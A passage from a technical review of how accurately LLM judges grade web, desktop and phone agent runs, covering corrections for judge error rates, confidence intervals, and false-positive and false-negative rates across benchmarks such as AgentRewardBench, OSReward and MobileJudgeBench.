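A more common difficulty is that a judge's error rates vary with the agent it is judging. Andrade and colleagues ran one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, on VisualWebArena runs by different agents. The judge had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 53% for an agent built on the same model, but 80% and 37% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agent succeeded on 31% of tasks, so the judge would accept about 50% of its runs. Correcting that 50% with the first agent's error rates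 gives a success rate of about −7%. The correction doubles the size of the error, from 19 percentage points too high to 38 too low.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the size of this error exactly. If *R*₀ and *F*₀ are the rates measured on earlier runs, and *R*ₐ and *F*ₐ are the rates that really apply to the new agent, the corrected success rate is off by

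$$\frac{s(R_a - R_0) + (1-s)(F_a - F_0)}{R_0 - F_0}$$

A judge's error rate can differ between agents even if it isn't told which agent it is grading, because agents produce different kinds of runs and some kinds are harder to judge. Andrade and colleagues found that three judge models on OSWorld accepted, on average, 59% of failed runs of up to 10 steps but only 11% of failed runs of more than 30. Error rates measured on an agent that takes many steps before failing will therefore be too low for one that stops early.

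A judge's error rates can also change between versions of the same agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents on SWE-bench, using the benchmark's tests as the reference. Raw verdicts misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 points, and correcting them with error rates measured on the older version increased that error to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted failed repairs more often when a more capable agent had written them.

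The correction can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology exam questions, where one was actually 4.8 points better. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put the better model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The raw verdicts also put that model behind, but by only 12.7 points.

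A safer method is to have people label a random sample of each agent's own runs. Fiedler describes one way to combine these labels with the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{y} + \lambda(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the share of the labelled runs that succeeded, and the two *q* terms are the judge's acceptance rates on all the runs and on the labelled sample. If the judge accepts a larger share of all the runs than of the sample, the sample's success rate is probably slightly too low, so the estimate moves up. The weight *λ* depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

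Ameur and colleagues compared two approaches in a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Reusing one pair of error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Labelling a random sample of runs and using a related estimator kept the bias below 0.3 points. However, people must then label new runs for every new agent, which is much of the work that a judge was supposed to save.

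### How much 100 runs can show

Chance adds another error, even when the judge's error rates are known. Suppose a judge accepts 55 of an agent's 100 runs. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 5 percentage points here. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 45% to 65%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that such intervals perform very poorly on small benchmarks, where they usually make the result look far more certain than it is. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. In this case the Wilson interval is nearly the same, from 45% to 64%, and the two differ more when the rate is close to 0 or 1.

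This interval is for the judged rate. Correcting its ends for a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 45% gives a true success rate between about 1% and 43%. This calculation treats both error rates as known exactly. Lee and colleagues' interval also includes the uncertainty in those rates. If they were estimated from 100 successful and 100 failed runs labelled by people, the interval runs from 0 to nearly 50%.

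Chance can also push the judged rate below the false positive rate, which makes the formula return a negative number. For the agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks, this would happen in about three out of ten batches of 100 runs. Researchers usually then report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when correcting a classifier's verdicts on pairs of review comments. A reported zero may therefore mean only that the judge could not tell a weak agent from one that never succeeds.

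Small samples also make measurements of judges imprecise. If people label 100 runs and 22 are successes, recall is calculated from only those 22. A judge that accepts 20 of them has a measured recall of 91%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 72% to 97%. If it also accepts 35 of the 78 failures, its false positive rate is 45%, with an interval from 34% to 56%. These intervals assume that the runs are independent, so they are too narrow when many tasks share a website or a template.

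## Error rates on web tasks

The earliest studies of judges on web tasks each reported a single agreement figure, between 80% and 85%. Later studies tested more agents and often counted the two kinds of error separately. They found large differences between judges and between tests of the same judge.

### The first figures, from 2024

Pan and colleagues scored their judges on a GPT-4 agent's WebArena runs, treating the benchmark's scripts as correct. Their GPT-4V judge, which is given only the last screenshot, matched the scripts on 80.6% of runs. Their two-stage judge, which combines a trained captioner with GPT-4, matched them on 82.1%, although Lù and colleagues later quoted 80.6% as the best result. Replacing GPT-4 with the open model Mixtral lowered the two-stage judge's agreement to 74.4%.

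These figures are less impressive than they look because the agent passed the scripts on only about 15% of tasks. A program that rejected every run would have agreed with the scripts about 85% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the GPT-4V judge. Even if the judge had missed no successes, so that every disagreement was a false positive, only about 45% of the runs it accepted would have passed.

WebArena's scripts reject many correct runs, so some of the disagreements were probably script errors. Pan and colleagues read 30 wrong verdicts from each judge. For the judges built on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, they traced about half to faulty reasoning and about 30% to ambiguity in the task or its success criteria. They also found that about 10% of the correct verdicts rested on incorrect reasoning.

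He et al. tested their WebVoyager judge on 300 tasks. When given every screenshot, GPT-4V agreed with the annotators' final labels 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. The three annotators' kappa with one another before discussion was also 0.70, and He et al. concluded that the judge was on a par with people. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because final labels contain fewer mistakes than one person's first verdicts. A single annotator would probably have agreed more closely with the final labels than with another annotator.

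He et al. did not report a false positive rate, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The judge accepted 58.3% of the runs. Given the kappa, people must have accepted roughly 51% to 61%, so the judge accepted between 15% and 22% of the failed runs.

### Six agents on Online-Mind2Web

In April 2025, Xue and colleagues published WebJudge together with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They labelled about 1,800 runs from six agents by hand. With OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini as the judge, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of runs, and WebVoyager's judge agreed on 78.7%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 83.6% and 73.9%.

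The last two columns of the table show WebJudge's error rates in each direction for each agent, calculated from its agreement with people and the success rates it reported. On Operator's 300 runs, for example, WebJudge with o4-mini gave 49 wrong verdicts. It accepted 175 runs, while people accepted 184, so it made nine more false negatives than false positives, or 29 false negatives and 20 false positives.

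| Agent | Success rate (people) | Agreement: WebJudge | Agreement: WebVoyager's judge | Agreement: last-screenshot judge | Failed runs WebJudge accepted | Successes WebJudge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 85.3% | – | 79.7% | 10% | 25% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 9% | 26% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 89.3% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 5% | 24% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 87.0% | 81.7% | 84.3% | 6% | 31% |
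| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 82.3% | 74.3% | 68.0% | 10% | 24% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 83.7% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 17% | 16% |
| All | | 85.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 9% | 23% |

All three judges here ran on o4-mini. Pan and colleagues designed the last-screenshot judge. There is no figure for WebVoyager's judge on SeeAct because SeeAct returns no final message.

WebJudge's advantage over the last-screenshot judge comes mostly from runs by the two strongest agents. The two judges' agreement rates were almost equal on Agent-E's runs, but WebJudge's was 14 points higher on Claude Computer Use 3.7's. The four weaker agents failed about 70% of their tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have had about 70% agreement on their runs, but only 39% on Operator's.

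Judges with similar agreement can also err in opposite directions. By the same calculation, WebJudge on GPT-4o, whose agreement was only two points lower, accepted about 20% of failed runs and rejected 11% of successes. It overstated the success rate of all six agents, while the o4-mini version understated it for all six.

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge-7B, the cheaper version that uses a small trained model to score screenshots, and it reached 87.0%. They trained that model on runs from three of the six agents. On the other three, WebJudge-7B averaged 86.0%, compared with 84.1% for the full o4-mini version.

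The comparison favors WebJudge in one respect, because the annotators worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots, the same evidence WebJudge uses. WebVoyager's judge also reads the agent's final message, and invented claims in that message often misled it.

### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench in the same month to test judges rather than agents. They took 100 tasks each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, 33 from AssistantBench and 18 from WorkArena. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL attempted the tasks, except that Llama 3.3 skipped VisualWebArena because it cannot read images. This produced 1,302 runs. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it could have had side effects, and whether the agent had repeated itself without making progress. Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development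 and tested judges on the other 1,106.

The twelve judges included both of Pan and colleagues' designs, now running on GPT-4o, and the NNetNav judge, running on Llama 3.3. The other nine were versions of a simple judge that makes one model call and receives the final page as either an accessibility tree or a screenshot. The twelve did not include WebVoyager's judge. Xue and colleagues later applied WebJudge to the same runs. The table shows the main results, with false positive rates calculated from precision and recall.

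| Judge | Judge model | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, accessibility tree | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Single call, accessibility tree | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| Single call, screenshot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Single call, accessibility tree | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| Single call, accessibility tree | GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
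| Last-screenshot judge (2024 design) | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| NNetNav's judge | Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |
| WebJudge | GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 9% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 4% |

The leading single-call judges are too close in precision to rank reliably. The GPT-4o judge's precision has a 95% interval from about 65% to 74%, which includes the precision of both Claude judges. NNetNav's judge is clearly worse at spotting failures, and on WebArena it accepted nearly half of the failed runs. WebJudge on o4-mini achieved precision well above 70%, a level none of the twelve judges had reached, but it rejected more than half of the successful runs.

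Results also varied between benchmarks. These are the figures for the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree:

| Benchmark | Test runs | Runs that succeeded | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 7% | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 29% | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20% |
| WebArena | 310 | 38% | 70.2% | 89.1% | 24% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 58% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7% |
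| WorkArena++ | 348 | 15% | 63.0% | 55.8% | 6% |

The judge accepted 20% of failed runs on VisualWebArena and 6% on WorkArena++. Its precision was similar on both because successes were much rarer on WorkArena++. It also missed a much larger share of the successes on WorkArena++. The AssistantBench percentages are based on only eight successful runs.

The judges were far worse at detecting side effects than at judging success. The experts found possible side effects in 72 test runs. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of them but flagged about 860 of the 1,106 runs in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also given the accessibility tree, caught 25 and flagged about 180. Repetition was much easier to detect, and the GPT-4o judge found 97% of the repetitive runs with a precision of 80%.

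### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench in April 2026 with two sets of runs by the small agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and Browserbase's annotators labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The table compares three judges' verdicts with the outcome labels. Each judge uses its original model, and the results are averaged over three runs of the judge.

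| Judge | Judge model | 140 runs: failures accepted | 140 runs: successes rejected | 140 runs: kappa | 106 runs: failures accepted | 106 runs: successes rejected | 106 runs: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

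Rosset and colleagues emphasise the Universal Verifier's false positive rates, which are by far the lowest. But the verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets. On the 106 runs, it rejected successful runs at more than twice the rate of either other judge.

The 1% figure also comes from the data Rosset and colleagues used to develop the judge. One of them revised it through 32 experiments over three weeks, checking each version against the labels of the 140 runs, and kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. This process fitted the judge to these runs and to how the experts labelled them, an advantage the other two judges did not have. The 8% figure comes from runs that were not used to develop the judge, so it better indicates how the judge performs on new ones.

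On the 106 runs, though, the annotators finalized their labels after reading the judge's reasoning. The judge accepted 5% of the runs they had initially labeled failures and rejected 62% of those they had initially labeled successes.

The published rates imply that only 17 of the 106 runs counted as successes under the final labels, so the Universal Verifier's 31% rejection rate on successes represents about five runs. The 95% Wilson interval for five out of 17 is 13% to 53%. The Universal Verifier accepted about seven failures and 12 successes, a precision of roughly 62%. WebVoyager's judge accepted about 53 failures and 15 successes, a precision of 22%.

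### Why the same judge does well in one study and badly in another

WebJudge on o4-mini appears in all of these comparisons, and its error rates differ widely between them.

| Runs | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, six agents (2025) | 9% | 23% |
| AgentRewardBench, four agents (2025) | 4% | 52% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B (2026) | 22% | 33% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B (2026) | 40% | 12% |

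The first and last rows use tasks from the same benchmark, so harder tasks are unlikely to explain why the false positive rate rose from 9% to 40%. The two rows differ in the agent and in how people labelled its runs.

Stricter labels account for part of the rise in WebJudge's false positive rate. The annotators counted about 29 of the 106 runs as successes before reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and 17 afterwards. Even if WebJudge had accepted all 12 relabeled runs, its false positive rate against the earlier labels would have been about 31%, still more than three times the 2025 figure.

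The evidence annotators used for their labels may matter more. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, an agent fails if it finds the right information but never reports it, or if it reports something its screenshots contradict. WebJudge cannot catch either mistake because its input doesn't include the agent's final message. This omission mattered less in 2025 because the annotators, like WebJudge, worked from screenshots and actions.

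Fara-7B often seems to make claims that are invented or contradicted. The Universal Verifier counted about 0.9 of them per run on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 0.4 for an agent built on GPT-5. These counts come from an automated judge rather than people, but they would help explain why WebJudge, which misses such claims, and WebVoyager's judge, which often accepts them, both did badly on Fara-7B's runs.

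How a run ends also affects how hard it is to judge. Rosset and colleagues found that 707 of the 1,302 runs in AgentRewardBench hit the step limit, and that experts labelled 94% of those as failures. Those failures make up about 70% of all failures in the collection. An agent that runs out of steps usually doesn't claim to have finished, so its failure should be easy to recognise. Fara-7B, by contrast, left only 5% of its Online-Mind2Web runs and 17% of its WebTailBench runs unfinished, so most of its failures ended with the agent stopping as if it were done.

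This suggests that the low false positive rates on AgentRewardBench partly reflect easy failures. If all of the GPT-4o judge's false positives were runs that the agent had ended itself, the judge would have accepted about 44% of those failures, compared with 13% of all failures. The true figure is somewhere between the two, but its exact value is unknown because Lù and colleagues' results do not separate these failures from the rest.

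The original agreement of 85.3% between WebVoyager's judge and people was measured on fairly easy tasks, using runs of at most 15 steps by He and colleagues' agent. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that runs a Google search and opens a result, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. The later move from GPT-4V to GPT-4o is unlikely to have caused the judge's decline, because on the original 300 tasks GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.72 with people, slightly higher than GPT-4V's. Nobody can now repeat the original measurement exactly, because GPT-4V is no longer available. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) therefore used GPT-4o with WebVoyager's method.

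A judge can also score well because its task is easier. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge running on GPT-4.1 mini agreed with human annotators on 48 of 50 results, with a kappa of 0.83. Both the judge and the annotators had the correct answers, so they only had to compare the agent's answer with the right one. The annotators had marked 43 of the 50 results as incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would have reached 86% agreement. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how accurately a model can judge a run without a reference answer.

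### Results with newer judge models

In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested newer models on AgentRewardBench, including GPT-5.6 and versions of Claude Opus and Claude Haiku. These judges had a precision of 77% to 89%, compared with 61% to 70% for Lù and colleagues' own judges in April 2025. Their recall was only 35% to 65%, compared with 76% to 90% for the earlier judges. The newer judges were therefore wrong less often when they accepted a run, but they rejected at least a third of the successful runs.

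Part of this change reflects a difference in strictness rather than ability. *To Jev or Not to Jev* also tested Kev-4B, a small model that scores each attempt, with scores above a chosen threshold counted as successes. At a threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, much like the judges of 2025. Its F1 of 75.0% was the highest in the comparison, although GPT-4o had scored 75.9% on the full test set in 2025. Raising the threshold until Kev-4B matched the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning reduced its recall to 29.3%.

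The gap is smaller when measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.887 for Kev-4B, about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and about 0.93 for Claude Opus. The larger models are better at telling successes from failures, but their default verdicts are cautious. The recall figures imply that the sample included only about 75 successful runs.

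Some of the rejected successes may actually have been failures. Rosset and colleagues' expert rechecked 30 of AgentRewardBench's successes. If the full set of successes contains the same share of failures as those 30, a judge that followed Rosset and colleagues' guidelines perfectly would have a measured recall of only about 73%. That could explain some of the newest judges' low recall, but not a recall of 35%.

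## Error rates on desktop and phone tasks

Desktop programs have no common equivalent of the text description that a judge can read alongside screenshots of a web page, so judges of desktop runs rely mostly on screenshots and the list of actions. Studies since late 2025 report judge accuracies from 31% to 97% on desktop and phone runs, and much of that range comes from how the researchers chose the runs.

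### Desktop runs from OSWorld

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) used existing runs by seven agents on OSWorld, whose tasks involve office programs, a code editor, an image editor and other Ubuntu software. Annotators labelled 139 runs as successes and 133 as failures, counting any run with a harmful side effect as a failure. The team left out runs of 25 steps or more and tasks that either no agent or almost every agent had completed.

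The team tested seven openly available judge models with two published prompts, showing the models one screenshot per step. With the ZeroGUI prompt, the model must describe each screenshot and then give a verdict. With the SE-WSM prompt, it must also identify redundant steps, the first error and a better action, which makes it stricter. The table gives the main results, with error rates calculated from the published recall and specificity.

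| Judge model | Prompt | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | ZeroGUI | 82.0% | 29% | 7% |
| GLM-4.5V | SE-WSM | 80.1% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | ZeroGUI | 72.8% | 35% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | SE-WSM | 75.4% | 18% | 31% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | ZeroGUI | 71.0% | 37% | 22% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | SE-WSM | 73.2% | 25% | 29% |
| SE-WSM-7B | SE-WSM | 54.8% | 9% | 80% |

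With GLM-4.5V, the stricter prompt changed accuracy by only two points, but it reduced the share of failed attempts judged successful from 29% to 17% and tripled the share of successful attempts judged failed.

Training models for computer use did not reliably make them better judges. GUI-OWL-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B with extra training in operating computers, was about two percentage points less accurate than the original with either prompt. That difference is only five or six runs, so the two models may be equally accurate. The same kind of training helped among the smaller 7B models, raising accuracy from 62.1% to 68.4% with one prompt and from 59.6% to 69.9% with the other. The team thinks the training adds knowledge of software but weakens general reasoning, and that a small model has less reasoning to lose.

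SE-WSM-7B was trained as a judge on only 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. On this wider range of software, it rejected 80% of the successful runs and was less accurate than the model it was trained from.

The team also combined three judges: Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the SE-WSM prompt and GLM-4.5V with each prompt. A majority vote reached 83.1% accuracy, one percentage point above the best single judge. The team preferred a stricter rule that gives a verdict only when all three judges agree. Under that rule, 89.8% of accepted runs had succeeded, compared with 82.9% for the most precise single model. Of the rejected runs, 93.3% had failed.

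However, the ensemble gives no verdict when its three judges disagree, which happened on about 94 of the 272 runs (35%), as calculated from the published rates. Someone collecting training examples can discard those runs, but someone scoring a benchmark cannot, because they are unlikely to be a random sample. The team designed the ensemble after studying these same runs and did not try it in training, so its precision on new runs could be lower.

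### Judging from the final screenshot

In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) tested a much simpler judge on macOS. They wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in applications, 1,260 in all. OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use agent and the open model UI-TARS attempted the tasks, and people labeled the results. The judge received only the task and the final screenshot. If it ruled the task unfinished, the agent got the judge's explanation and one more try.

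| Judge model | Operator | Anthropic's agent | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68% | 66% | 70% |
| InternVL 2-8B | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 56% | 61% | 52% |

Sumyk and Kosovan describe these accuracies as consistently high, but the best of the fifteen is 73%, and always giving the more common verdict would score at least 50%. These figures do not separate false positives from false negatives. The extra try raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms. That gain includes any improvement a second attempt would have brought without the judge's explanation.

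*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, March 2026) tested the same five models on three existing benchmarks, again with only the final screenshot. This time the reference labels came from the benchmarks' own checkers, so a disagreement could be the checker's mistake. Accuracy was 82% to 91% on macOSWorld, 68% to 79% on OSWorld and 66% to 75% on Windows Agent Arena. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also agreed with each other most on macOSWorld (kappa 0.76) and least on Windows Agent Arena (0.66).

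Sumyk and Kosovan conclude that judging gets harder in more complex or varied environments. Their earlier study makes it hard to attribute this to the operating system, because GPT-4o scored 91% on macOSWorld but only 61% to 69% on the human-labelled macOS tasks, given the same kind of evidence. The tasks, agents and labels all differed between the two studies, and any of these could matter more than whether the computer runs macOS or Windows.

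*CUAAudit* also used the Brier score to measure calibration, or how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the actual result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A perfect score is 0, and a judge that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.058 on macOSWorld, 0.074 on OSWorld and 0.091 on Windows, while the three open models scored between 0.097 and 0.167.

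GPT-4o's score of 0.091 on the Windows tasks looks too good for its accuracy. It was wrong on 29% of them, and if a verdict switches from failure to success at 50%, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25. The score would then mean that GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged no more than about 56% when it was wrong. A judge with such low confidence in its wrong verdicts could pass nearly all of them to a person, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

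### Thirty judges on phone tasks

MobileJudgeBench gives a fuller picture for phones. Wang and colleagues crossed six judging methods with five judge models, which made 30 judges, and ran each on all 931 labelled Android runs. Four of the methods came from phone benchmarks:

- SPA-Bench's judge sees every screenshot, with marks showing where the agent tapped.
- AndroidArena's reads a text record of the actions and screen elements.
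- A3's final-state judge sees the last screenshot and its element tree.
- A3's other judge first lists the states that the task requires, then looks for each one in the screenshots.

The fifth was the single-call judge from AgentRewardBench. The sixth was the paper's own simple baseline, which receives the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots sampled evenly from the run.

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The table shows some of the 30 judges. The share of failed attempts that each judge accepted as successful was calculated from its recall and balanced accuracy.

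| Method | Judge model | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
| Simple baseline | GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 14% | 5% |
| AgentRewardBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 13% | 13% |
| SPA-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 8% | 22% |
| SPA-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| A3, required states | GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 6% | 36% |
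| A3, final state | GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 7% | 38% |

SPA-Bench's method using Qwen2.5-VL-72B and A3's required-states method using GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate, but the first marked 40% of failed runs as successful and the second only 6%. Even the most accurate judge marked about one in seven failed runs as successful.

Errors depend on the judging method as well as the judge model. GPT-5-mini rejected 38% of successful runs with A3's final-state method but 5% with the simple baseline, which shows it far more of the run.

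### Four platforms under one procedure

The studies so far each cover one kind of device or rely on scripts for the labels. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected new runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Annotators wrote and cross-checked the tasks, and agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted them. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 1,019 runs, 440 successful and 579 failed.

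The three annotators were unanimous on 75% of the runs, and any two of them agreed on 83.3%. Sun and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.797 after a calibration. With yes-or-no labels, 83.3% agreement ordinarily gives an alpha of at most about 0.67, so the annotators probably found these runs harder to judge than 0.797 suggests. The reviewers discarded 109 runs rather than force a label on them.

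Sun and colleagues then tested 27 judge models under the same procedure, giving each one the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. They also reported results on a hard subset of 284 runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. The agent failed in about 70% of these hard runs.

| Judge model | All runs: accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Hard runs: accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
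|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 9% | 69.7% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12% | 8% | 67.3% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 20% | 3% | 57.0% | 56% | 14% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 14% | 13% | 60.2% | 42% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 8% | 27% | 63.0% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31% | 3% | 39.4% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 54% | 0% | 31.1% | 98% | 1% |

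Most of the 27 models were lenient, and overall, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. GPT-5.2, however, made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a small open model, on runs where several strong judges agreed on the verdict. It accepted 42% of the hard failures, compared with 86% for the model it was trained from.

On the hard runs, Claude Opus 4.8 was no more accurate than a program that marks every run as a failure, although its balanced accuracy was 70%. It misjudged nearly a third of the successes and nearly a third of the failures. Some of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. The reviewers found and corrected wrong labels on 18 of 373 candidate runs while choosing the subset.

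Together, the two sets of published accuracies imply that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o were all right 97% to 98% of the time on the 735 runs outside the hard subset. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.8's advantage over GPT-4o, a model two years older, comes from the 284 hard runs. The two models would score about equally on a benchmark with few such runs.

### Runs selected for difficulty

Two later benchmarks consist largely of difficult runs. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced CUAStepBench in *SeekJudge*. It has 278 human-labelled runs across 177 applications on several platforms. They kept runs for which an early version of their own judge had little confidence in either verdict, so the set is harder than ordinary agent runs.

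| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| CUAJudge on GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.5 to judge the runs. It was wrong less often than the human expert when it accepted a run, but it missed twice as many successes. About a fifth of the runs the expert accepted were failures according to the reference labels, so even a good judge is unlikely to come near 100% here. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* takes results for newer judges, and submitters must publish every model call behind their results.

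*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people instead of agents. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves doing each one on Windows, Linux or macOS. Pairing a recording with the other instruction turns competent work into a failure, because the person completed a slightly different request. The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures made this way, with a median length of 121 steps.

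The main test set contains 528 items that three other models had often misjudged. GPT-5.5, again working through Codex, had the highest balanced accuracy, 80.9%. It accepted 10% of failures and rejected 28% of successes. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code accepted 25% of failures and rejected 23% of successes. The open model Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once, accepted 38% of failures but rejected only 6% of successes. On the 683 easier items, all three had balanced accuracies between 92% and 96%.

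Unlike an agent's usual failures, these show nothing visibly wrong in the recording, and the judge has to notice that one requirement doesn't match. The benchmark is therefore a good test of how closely a judge reads the instruction, but its error rates are weak evidence of how often a judge would accept an agent that gave up early.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports far better results for a judge of agents that combine mouse clicks with typed commands. Three annotators, who did not know the judge's scores, reviewed 480 accepted runs and 480 rejected ones from 16 applications. They found that 475 of the accepted runs were full successes and the other five were partly complete, while 25 of the rejected runs were full successes. After weighting for how often the judge accepts runs, its agreement with the annotators was 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.94. These figures imply that the judge accepts roughly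 1% of failed runs and rejects 4% to 5% of successful ones.

That is close to what the leading models achieved on OSReward's easier runs. This result shows that a judge can be very accurate on a particular collection of tasks, but the same judge might do worse on runs selected for difficulty.

### How much of the difference is the platform

The next table puts the leading judges side by side.

| Benchmark | Runs | Share that succeeded | Judge model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
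|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUARewardBench | Ubuntu, under 25 steps | 51% | GLM-4.5V | 29% | 7% |
| MobileJudgeBench | Android | 53% | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 4% |
| OSReward | Web, Windows, Ubuntu, Android | 43% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% |
| OSReward, hard runs | Same | 30% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 30% |
| AgentHorizon, main set | Windows, Linux, macOS | 43% | GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% |

Phone runs look easier to judge than desktop runs in the first two rows, but those rows use different judge models. Comparing results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is fairer because both studies tested it. It correctly judged 71% to 77% of the desktop runs in CUARewardBench and 80% to 86% of the phone runs in MobileJudgeBench. The prompts, agents and tasks still differ. CUARewardBench also left out the tasks that almost every agent had completed, which may have removed some runs that were easy to judge.

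OSReward controls for more, since every judge model followed the same procedure and one team labelled all the runs. On its hard subset, average accuracy was lowest for Windows and highest for phones. This is the best available evidence that the platform affects accuracy, but it doesn't separate platform from run length, because phone runs take around a dozen steps while desktop runs can take a hundred. The Windows result is also uncertain because the full set has only 105 Windows runs.

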